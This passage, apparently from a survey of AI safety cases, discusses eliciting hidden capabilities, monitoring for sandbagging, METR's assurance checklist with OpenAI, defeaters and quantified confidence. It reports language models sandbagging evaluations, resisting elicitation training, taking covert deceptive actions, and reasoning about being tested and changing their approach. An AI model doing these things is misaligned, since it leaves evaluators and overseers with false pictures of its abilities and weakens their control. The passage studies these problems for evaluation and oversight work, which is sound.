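- The demonstrations show the approach that is best for this particular model.

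The last of these resembles Clymer and colleagues' worry that the demonstrations may not cover the model's best method. Training on the wrong method can also make the model perform worse. If a model is much better at solving physics problems by simulation than by deriving exact solutions, training it only on demonstrations of derivations will make it less likely to run simulations.

The requirement that training and test tasks come from the same distribution is also hard to meet outside multiple-choice tests. In a long hacking task, each action changes what the model sees next, so after twenty steps it may be in a situation that none of the demonstrations covered. In 2024, it was an open question whether an advanced model could use that difference to sandbag.

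People can't provide demonstrations of abilities they don't have. For example, evaluators can train a model on known kinds of software flaw but, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, not on kinds that nobody has discovered.

### Later tests of hidden abilities

Research in 2025 mostly confirmed that fine-tuning is effective on models of this kind. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) found that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities where a simpler method, adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, failed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built sandbagging models and another tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test distribution fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model, but a large improvement after training was a less reliable sign of sandbagging, because models that weren't sandbagging could also improve.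 The tests used locked models as stand-ins for real sandbagging, and a correct demonstration may not be available for open-ended tasks.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, developed another way of intervening in a model's internal activity. Across eleven locked models, their method recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance, about the same as fine-tuning. They also calibrated it on grade-school science questions and used it to bring out withheld hazardous knowledge, which could spare evaluators from assembling dangerous training material. However, the adjustment that works depends on how the sandbagging arose, which evaluators of a real model might not know.

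The most important counterevidence came in November 2026. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* compared several elicitation methods on four test models derived from Mistral, an open-weight model. On one password-locked model, five solved examples in the prompt produced 58% accuracy, while full fine-tuning averaged only 28% and varied widely across five trials. On a model whose developers had suppressed the ability in another way, accuracy was 27% with the examples and 58% with fine-tuning.

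An evaluator who used only one of these methods would have seriously underestimated one of the two models. It is unclear why fine-tuning did so much worse here than in 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that the outcome depends on both how firmly the ability is locked and how strong the elicitation is. In their small-scale test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterward.

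A safety case therefore needs to say more than "we fine-tuned the model." It should say which methods the evaluators tried and report the highest score. It would help even more to show that the same procedure recovers known hidden abilities from a similar model. Reviewers could then estimate how often the procedure misses a capable model, which determines how strongly a failed test indicates that a model lacks the ability.

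Even then, a deliberately locked model is an imperfect stand-in for an ordinary model with an ability that evaluators have missed. Its developers first trained it to be good at the task, so its ability may be easier to elicit. The experiments also test only whether fine-tuning reveals what some prompt could have revealed, not how much new tools or an agent framework might add.

### Three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging

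Fine-tuning is one way to prevent sandbagging. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests that a developer could instead argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, or that any sandbagging would have been caught.

The argument from incapacity relies on tests of whether the model can reason strategically about deceiving its overseers. It is the simplest argument, but it is partly circular. A model that can sandbag might also sandbag on these tests, so the developer can't use the model's inability to sandbag as evidence that these particular tests are accurate.

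The argument from monitoring relies on reading what the model writes while it works, including its reasoning trace, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. If the model has to write out a plan to underperform, a monitor can look for that plan. The argument fails if the model can disguise its reasoning or plan without writing the plan down. The developer therefore needs evidence that the traces are informative, as well as evidence that they contain nothing suspicious.

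Developers can also look for sandbagging by comparing successive models. If larger models have steadily improved at a dangerous task and the latest one does worse than expected, developers should investigate. Developers who rely on this comparison must assume that the ability grows predictably and that the models are comparable. A smooth trend is less reassuring if the earlier models were sandbagging too, because the expected score would then be too low.

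In 2024 it was reasonable to treat a model's resistance to training as a remote possibility. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) showed that models deliberately built to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning could do so on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on others, although monitors could detect the simple forms of resistance. The result does not cover training on demonstrations. But where evaluators have no good demonstrations to use, the assumption that a model will not resist training now needs evidence.

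Ordinary models have also acted deceptively in tests. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 took covert, deceptive actions in about 2.5% of runs in situations designed to tempt it, about half the rate of OpenAI's earlier model o3. One situation tested whether the model would report false measurements to an auditor. Deception at this low rate doesn't show that the model would sandbag on a capability evaluation, but it makes "our model would never deceive us" a poor side-claim.

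### The 40-task example with better elicitation

In the earlier example, non-experts with the model solved 7 of 40 vulnerability-finding tasks on average, and apprentices without it solved 14. Suppose the developer improves the scaffolding, and the non-experts' average rises to 11. The developer then fine-tunes the model on expert demonstrations, and the average rises to 13. The last column of this table uses the same simple model of chance as before, with 25 people in each group.

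| Setup | Average score | Margin below 14 | Margin in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Better scaffolding | 11 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Better scaffolding and fine-tuning | 13 | 1 | 1.2 |

The developer can truthfully claim in every row that the model scored below the threshold. If the developer had stopped after the first row, its report would have shown a comfortable margin of seven tasks, but most of that margin came from weak elicitation. After fine-tuning, the remaining gap is so small that chance could easily explain it.

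A conservative threshold helps only if the developer also tries the better scaffolding, or if the buffer is larger than any increase in score the developer has missed. If the highest score allowed had been 10, the model would have passed with the original setup and failed with the better scaffolding.

The developer might instead try to extrapolate to the ceiling. The first improvement added 4 tasks and the second added 2. If each further improvement adds half as much as the one before, the score will approach 13 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 15, which is above the threshold. Two improvements are far too few to establish such a pattern, and they were of different kinds. Still, to claim that the ceiling was below 14, the developer would have to explain why the gains should stop almost immediately.

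It could also look at why the model failed the other 27 tasks. If a tool crash caused two of the failures, fixing the tool might raise the score to 15 without changing the model. METR published guidelines on elicitation in 2024, and its later evaluations include this kind of check.

The relevant score depends on the scope of the safety case. If attackers can only use the developer's website and can't fine-tune the model, the developer might argue that 11 is the relevant score, provided that nobody can steal the weights. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it has to use 13 and allow for attackers who fine-tune the model better than it did. The inability argument for this threat model has then more or less failed, and the developer would do better to argue from safeguards.

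### OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist

Outside evaluators usually can't check the most important assumptions about elicitation themselves, because they don't know how the company trained the model or whether its staff have a tool that makes the model perform much better. In 2025, METR tried to deal with this by asking OpenAI directly.

METR spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5. According to the system card, the report OpenAI published with the release, METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, significantly mislead researchers about its capabilities, sabotage AI development, or replicate itself outside human control. METR thought these conclusions had some margin and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

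METR mainly measured GPT-5's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. It estimated this at about 2 hours and 15 minutes, up from an hour and a half for o3, with a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR also found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and METR was confident that these failures reflected real limits and not broken tasks or poor elicitation.

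To interpret these results, METR had to make assumptions that its tests couldn't support. It sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about them. The system card sets METR's assumptions beside summaries of OpenAI's answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to hide relevant information or otherwise make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
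| The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage research was unlikely to be much greater than that of existing models | The measured capabilities fit the trend in effective compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| METR's results were consistent with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

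In safety-case terms, the left column contains side-claims and the right column contains evidence for them. The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. METR used an automated monitor to review 789 runs for signs of sandbagging, and the monitor found no clear evidence of it. This result is reassuring only if a sandbagging model would have revealed its intentions in its reasoning traces. OpenAI's statement that it had not trained the model to hide such reasoning makes this more plausible.

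When METR's staff read some of GPT-5's traces, they found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach as a result. In one case it correctly identified the exact test. METR had not used rigorous countermeasures and believed that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. METR thought GPT-5 was probably far from capable of this, but that models closer to dangerous levels would need stronger methods, perhaps including better elicitation by fine-tuning.

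The wording of the assurances also matters, because an assurance about techniques that "drastically" improve performance does not cover one that improves it moderately. This may not have made much difference for GPT-5, since METR judged the model to be far from the level of concern. But in the last row of the 40-task example, the same assurance would be nearly worthless, because a technique that helped the model solve one more task would be enough to reach the threshold.

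METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. But the public can't read the full exchange. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said in an online comment that METR had redacted further details and specific language about the checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Outside readers can therefore see what kind of assurance OpenAI gave, but not exactly what it committed to.

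### The second use of the checklist

METR used the checklist again in November 2025 for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and added two assumptions. The first was that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI. OpenAI answered that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. The second, which OpenAI supported with confidential information, concerned METR's forecast of how capable OpenAI's models could become within six months.

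OpenAI's assurance about elicitation had also changed. It had previously said that it knew of no techniques or tools that drastically improved performance, but now it said that it had shared any such techniques with METR. This is arguably a better assurance, because a developer with powerful internal tools can still give it truthfully.

METR said it had not verified the answers and was assuming they were true. It had sent the questions on November 5 and received answers to the most critical ones on November 10.

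METR could test some of the other assumptions itself. It tried two other kinds of scaffolding, and both seemed to do worse than its own. It allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. When it excluded seven tasks that turned out to be flawed, the estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 28 minutes. When it also counted runs in which the model had cheated as successes, the estimate rose to about 5 hours and 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. These checks are good evidence for the elicitation side-claim because they show how much the result changes with the method.

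The evidence against sandbagging was weaker. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of it. The monitor it used for most of them had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging reasoning in earlier tests. If a model had openly planned to sandbag in five of the transcripts, and the monitor's errors were independent, the monitor would have had about a 0.04% chance of missing all five (0.21^5). This calculation doesn't apply to a model that doesn't write its plan down. METR called its evidence weak and wrote that it was less confident than it would like to be.

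OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Some assumptions may be impossible to test under any arrangement of this kind. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that ordinary testing before deployment can't establish whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

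### What developers reported about elicitation

Most readers of an evaluation have only the developer's public report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what such a report should contain. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives.

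Three criteria concern elicitation. The report should identify the exact model version the evaluators tested. It should state which safety measures were active during the test and how the evaluators adapted to them, since a model that refuses to answer may look incapable. It should also describe the elicitation techniques in enough detail. Under other criteria, the report should state what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

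If any of this information could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party. They stress that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A developer could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test, but readers could then see that the test was poor.

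*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in the spring of 2025. None gave full details of elicitation for any test, and none specified concretely what evidence would have falsified its conclusions. The o3 report described evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities, so readers had particular reason to ask how hard the evaluators had tried to elicit them.

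In one of their examples, an easier question format may have hidden a difference between two models. OpenAI tested o3 on multiple-choice virology questions with one correct choice each, and it scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. The test's makers later used a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

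Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because the details could help attackers or have commercial value. They examined only three reports, all published before the standard existed, and acknowledge that other people might grade them differently. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. But a reviewer of a safety case based only on these public reports would have had to take the elicitation side-claim largely on trust.

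## 2025: defeaters and degrees of confidence

Reviewers may doubt that a developer brought out a model's full ability. They need a place to record that doubt and a rule for how it affects the rest of the safety case. The template by Goemans and colleagues named eight defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, but had no systematic way to handle them, and it treated every supported claim as simply true. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues worked on both problems using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby had developed mainly for conventional systems such as aircraft controls.

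### Where defeaters come from

The idea of a defeater comes from the study of defeasible reasoning, in which a person draws a justified conclusion but may have to withdraw it after learning more. Someone who sees a wall that looks red has good reason to think it is red. If she then notices a red lamp shining on it, the lamp is a defeater because it removes that reason, although the wall may still be red.

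Engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but Bloomfield and colleagues observed in 2021 that they often do so implicitly. Eliminative argumentation makes the questions explicit. Engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim and become more confident in it as they rule each one out. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces this approach to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing scientific theories by refuting the reasons they might be false.

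As in the bridge example, defeaters can attack the claim, the evidence or the inference in a capability evaluation. A developer might claim that its model can't bring non-experts up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking infrastructure. Its evidence would be the earlier test, in which non-experts with the model solved 7 of 40 tasks and apprentices solved 14.

- **Rebutting:** an outside researcher shows that non-experts using the model break into a replica of a power company's network as often as apprentices do. This contradicts the claim directly, whatever the test found.
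- **Undermining:** the logs show that a software fault ended many of the non-experts' sessions after ten minutes. The score of 7 is no longer reliable.
- **Undercutting:** the participants used a version of the model without web search, but the product on sale has it. The score is accurate and still doesn't support the claim about the product.

Each kind of defeater needs a different response. The developer can address the software fault by rerunning the test, but needs a different test to address the missing web search. If the researcher's result holds up, more testing won't help, and the developer has to change the model or the claim.

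### Resolving a defeater or living with it

In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer can attach a vague doubt to any part of the argument. The affected claim then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Someone then has to turn the doubt into a specific statement and investigate it.

As with the bridge, the developer then has to either refute the defeater or change the system or the argument. In the web search example, it could repeat the study with search switched on, which would refute the defeater if the scores stayed the same, or it could limit the safety case to a product without search. Later reviewers with the same question can find the answer in the record.

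A correct defeater usually leaves a claim unsupported without proving it false. The product with web search may be harmless, but the developer hasn't yet shown that it is.

The remaining option is to accept a defeater as a residual doubt. The developer must then show that the risk is below an agreed threshold, taking into account how likely the developer is to have misjudged the doubt and the worst that could result. Individually minor doubts can add up, and Bloomfield and Rushby write that ten doubts of a certain kind might be acceptable but a hundred might not be. In the 40-task test, one answer that the grading software may have misgraded would hardly matter, but seven could eliminate the margin of safety.

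A safety case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning everyone is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This is a very high standard for frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody understands a large language model that well. An inability argument is meant to avoid this problem by relying on what the model fails to do, but its side-claims about sandbagging and elicitation also require understanding how the model works.

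### Assurance 2.0 and the cyber template

Barrett and colleagues, who worked in a program run by Arcadia Impact, focused on the template's branch about novel attacks, especially their hypothetical claim that the developer can take the system offline within seven days. The three claims below it, about monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the system down, each rest on a piece of evidence and a side-claim. Another side-claim, about delays, brings the total to seven elements. None of them is a test score, so the exercise is more informative about combining doubts than about capability evaluations.

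To find defeaters, they recommend having opponents challenge the people who write the safety case, first from inside the company and then from outside it. They cite a missile defense system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Clymer and colleagues had made a similar recommendation, for a separate risk case.

The writers of a safety case should also search for flaws themselves. In a pre-mortem, for example, they imagine that the case has failed and look for the most likely reason. Barrett and colleagues add a checklist with an example for each question. A developer might notice that "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than further down, or that its proxy task is so difficult that a dangerous model could also fail it.

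Barrett and colleagues could not solve one problem with residual doubts. Monitoring might miss a novel attack, and the developer must assess that risk before accepting the doubt. But the template relies on monitoring because nobody can predict what such an attack would look like, so nobody can say how likely or harmful it would be. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand unforeseen attacks.

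### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues next tried to estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to be correct. They used a Delphi procedure, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. They lacked the time and contacts to assemble human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel went through at most five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

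Before using the panel on the template, the researchers tested it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events actually happened. This is only modest support for using the panel, because good calibration doesn't require telling likely events from unlikely ones. If half of the events had happened, a forecaster who answered 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated.

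For the eight defeaters, the panel produced these estimates:

| Defeater | Probability that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Attackers have better data for fine-tuning than the evaluators | 73% |
| Harm happens faster than monitoring can respond | 71% |
| Serious methods of attack remain secret | 69% |
| Combined scores misrepresent real ability | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a system down | 67% |
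| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Evaluators don't know about others' improvements to the model | 62% |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | 19% |

On these figures, at least one of the eight defeaters is probably correct. The probability that all eight are mistaken can't exceed 27%, because the most likely one has a 73% chance of being correct. If the eight were independent, that probability would be about 0.03%. But the estimates describe the template before anyone has tried to fix it, and Barrett and colleagues expected further work to weaken or eliminate most of the defeaters.

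Ten runs of the procedure gave similar results, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because copies of one model share the same training and probably the same mistakes. The model's training data also ended in October 2023, before most of the research on sandbagging, so the 19% for scheming is especially doubtful. Barrett and colleagues expected people to use human experts for now, alone or with help from AI.

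### How small doubts add up

To calculate confidence in the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues used made-up probabilities instead of the panel's. They gave the three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% given the evidence, the matching side-claims 80%, 90% and 70%, and the side-claim about delays 80%. If the seven are independent, the probability that all hold is the product of these figures, about 17%.

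They also used a more cautious method, the "sum of doubts". The doubts of 40%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 30% and 20% add up to 150%. Since the total is more than 100%, this method supports no confidence at all.

They then worked backward from 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, which would require about 99.3% confidence in each element (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). The two methods give almost the same answer. It is hard to imagine anyone being 99.3% sure that executives will shut down a profitable product within a day. The seven elements are only a fragment of the safety case, and with 40 elements, each would need about 99.9%. Barrett and colleagues concluded that confidence in a complete version of the template "could easily drop very low, even to zero".

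The same numbers can help a developer decide which defeater to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues begin with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case, since such changes could make other work useless. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Here, probability is the chance that the defeater is correct, impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the developer refuted the defeater, and effort is the work needed to determine whether the defeater is correct. The developer chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃.

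In the paper's example, one defeater is that novel attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. It has a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6, and refuting it would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, an impact of 0.08. The other defeater is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. It has a probability of 0.65, an effort of 0.8 and an impact of 0.03. With all weights set to 1, the first defeater scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, so the developer should investigate the unnoticed attacks first.

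With these weights, impact makes almost no difference to the ranking. If refuting the first defeater added nothing to confidence, it would still score 1.25 and rank first. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact figures are much smaller than the probabilities, and they advise developers to check how the ranking changes with the weights. The formula also favors defeaters that are probably correct, even though impact measures the benefit of showing that they are mistaken.

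To assign probabilities, the developer has to write down every side-claim and look for reasons to doubt it. Barrett and colleagues found that this can improve the safety case, even though the confidence figure it produced was not useful. They thought a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators was a more realistic goal than a trustworthy number.

### What thirty failures prove

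A developer with test results can start from firmer numbers than these. Suppose a model tries to exploit a piece of software 30 times and fails every time. Its true success rate, p, could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)^30. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 30 attempts less than 5% of the time, so 9.5% is the 95% upper bound on p.

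An upper bound of 9.5% per attempt is not very reassuring, because attackers can try repeatedly. At that rate, they would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 63% of the time. To lower the bound to 1%, evaluators would need 299 attempts with no successes.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same difficulty in aviation. Testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show that an aircraft meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But regulators can certify aircraft because, before testing starts, the design and earlier checks already give them good reason to expect few or no critical faults. Developers of frontier AI have much less basis for that expectation.

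The calculation also leaves out most of what the earlier side-claims cover. It assumes that the attempts are independent, but one broken tool could cause all 30 failures. The bound applies only to the prompts, tools and kind of task tested, not to better scaffolding or a real power grid.

### How much a failed test should change a reviewer's mind

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The test misses 10% of capable models, and 95% of incapable models fail it, as they should. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is capable even though it failed is

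(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%.

If weak elicitation makes the test miss half of all capable models, the probability that a model is capable despite a negative result becomes 0.1 / 0.86, or about 11.6%. The test report would look the same with or without weak elicitation.

The 20% is a judgment, and another reviewer could easily start elsewhere:

| Probability before the test | After a failed test that misses 10% | After a failed test that misses 50% |
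|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 34.5% |

The final probabilities vary widely, but in every row the weaker test leaves between three and a half and five times as much doubt as the stronger one. Reviewers who can't agree on the starting probability can still agree that better elicitation matters a lot. Reducing false alarms matters much less here. If 99% of incapable models failed, instead of 95%, the 11.6% would fall only to 11.2%.

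The miss rate is the hardest number to obtain. It has to count misses caused by weak elicitation and sandbagging and, if the claim is about real attacks, by unsuitable proxy tasks. Experiments with password-locked models can help estimate part of it, but only for abilities hidden in a similar way. The calculation also treats capability as something a model either has or lacks, which ignores the margin of safety.

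Repeating the test may not help. If two failures were independent, the 11.6% would drop to 6.5%. But if a bad prompt caused the first failure, it will probably cause the second too. Bloomfield and Rushby show that new evidence adds most when reviewers, given what they already know, would be surprised to see it if the claim were false. So if a model has failed a test with prompting, a failure after fine-tuning is more informative than another failure with the same prompt.

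### Five claims at 95%

If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five subclaims in Clymer and colleagues' inability argument, and the subclaims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

The claims probably aren't independent, since one careless team could make mistakes in several of them. Each of the five claims has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 25%, and the probability that all five are true is at least 75%. This lower bound holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence. The probability is highest, at 95%, if the claims are always true or false together.

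The 77% figure is the probability that the argument is sound, not that the model is harmless. The calculation also omits any necessary claim that the developer forgot. If the developer notices the gap and adds a sixth claim at 95%, the result falls to 74%, even though the safety case has improved.

Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use in August 2025. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose the calculation according to why an argument has several parts. They keep the old methods for some cases, including chains like the seven-day response, where every step has to succeed.

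When two different methods support the same claim, the combined doubt is the product of their separate doubts. In a software example, 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automated analysis of the code leave a doubt of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. This assumes that the methods fail independently. If the engineers are only 90% sure of that, the confidence falls to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. When developers can't defend independence, they can more cautiously use the higher of the two confidence figures. That would be sensible for two elicitation methods that the same sandbagging model could defeat.

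When the parts cover separate situations, such as different hazards, the method takes a weighted average of the confidence in each. If three situations account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 90%, 95% and 80%, the overall figure is 90.5%. This makes sense for a machine that faces one situation at a time. It fits misuse less well, because attackers can try every route at once and need only one to work. If the three situations were attack routes, the probability that all three are closed could be no higher than 80%, the lowest of the three figures.

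### The dispute over numbers

Critics object that such figures look more precise than the judgments behind them. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases. They slightly changed the proposers' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners from *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single reliable number.

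Numerical estimates can also lead people to disregard better information. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about its rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too optimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby give this example in their 2025 report, although they defend the use of numbers.

Their counterexample is the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Decision-makers had read that the plan had a "fair chance" and interpreted the phrase differently. Safety cases have the same problem with words like "unlikely" and "sufficient". If one reviewer says 2.6% and a colleague says 12%, they can at least see that they disagree and find out which assumption caused the difference.

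The two sides are closer than they seem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little and recommend using the calculations to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they had already argued that no single measure can capture confidence. The calculations above support this position, because the final probability depends heavily on the starting judgment, while every calculation shows the benefit of better elicitation. A developer that reports only the 2.6% therefore leaves out the most useful part of its analysis. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise reports that reviewers found the process of weighing evidence valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

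Another possibility is to put the number in the claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing a vague claim such as "The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk" with something like "the probability of losses above a stated amount is no more than 1%". The developer would then need evidence for that figure, and reviewers would separately judge how much they trust the argument. A weather forecaster similarly predicts a 70% chance of rain and also knows how reliable such forecasts have been. But forecasters can check their predictions against thousands of past days, and AI developers have very few comparable cases.

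### Defeater Cards

In eliminative argumentation, engineers can measure progress without probabilities by counting how many defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes this count as a "Baconian probability". If a developer has resolved six of the eight defeaters in the cyber template, the figure is 6|8. This doesn't reflect how serious the other two are, and a developer could raise it to 18|20 by adding and resolving a dozen trivial defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that confidence should depend on the severity of defeaters as well as their number.

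Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, call this kind of manipulation "defeater hacking". They reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers documented defeaters inconsistently, often without recording who had raised them or why someone had dismissed them. In June 2026 they proposed a standard form based on 16 criteria. Each card has an identifier, a date, a version and a status, such as open or mitigated, followed by six groups of questions. A card for the 40-task test might look like this:

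| Question | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| What does the defeater challenge? | The claim that a score of 7 reflects what attackers could achieve |
| Why does it matter? | The test used basic scaffolding, and better scaffolding could remove the seven-task margin |
| Who raised it? | An outside reviewer who builds hacking agents |
| When does it apply? | From release, and again whenever someone publishes better scaffolding |
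| Where does it apply? | To users who can connect the model to their own software |
| How did the developer respond? | It retested with better scaffolding and the score rose to 11; it has not yet tried fine-tuning |

The last entry should also record how reliable the response is and what risk remains. This card's status would be "open". A reader of the safety case would learn that the margin had shrunk from seven tasks to three and that a further test could shrink it again, neither of which appears in the original score.

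Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft and on a molecular device for uses such as drug delivery. The original argument about the drone was based on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable. The drone's card records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors, and that the proposed remedy isn't available on every aircraft.

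Writing a card also exposes defeaters that are too vague to investigate. Gohar and colleagues found several in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." The equivalent for a capability evaluation would be "The evaluators may have missed something." The card's author would have to say what the evaluators might have missed and how it would affect the result.

They have not yet tested the cards with users, and they acknowledge that thorough documentation takes a lot of time. The cards also would not prevent defeater hacking, since a developer could document minor problems in detail and leave out the serious ones.

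## 2025 and 2026: evaluation arguments in company practice

Anthropic began to require arguments as well as test results in October 2024, a month before Goemans and colleagues published their template. Its 2023 policy had fixed the tests in advance, but version 2.0 required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Evaluators now had to match the effort they expected from real attackers and estimate informally how much the model might still improve.

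This was an inability argument, although it was not called one. A model's existing safeguards could stay in place only if someone had made the case that the model was not close to dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4 and the argument that replaced inability

The argument first failed with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not concluded that the model did. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

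Anthropic therefore treated uncertainty about a dangerous capability as if the capability were present, which is also how missing evidence is treated in a safety case. This meant it didn't have to settle a question that its tests couldn't answer. If it was wrong, the result was some unnecessary filtering, which can inconvenience biologists with legitimate questions.

Once a developer can't argue that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, it has to defend a claim about the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic later wrote that, to do this, the developer should make a strong argument that using its products or stealing the model's weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's main evidence comes from filters that detect and block dangerous requests, and from red teams and paid outsiders who look for jailbreaks, or ways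 around the filters. It also needs evidence that an opportunistic thief couldn't take the weights.

Much of this evidence is still negative, so it is only as good as the red team's search. The new claim can also become false much faster than the old one. Better scaffolding usually weakens an inability claim over months, whereas a jailbreak posted online can let everyone bypass the filters the same day. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt.

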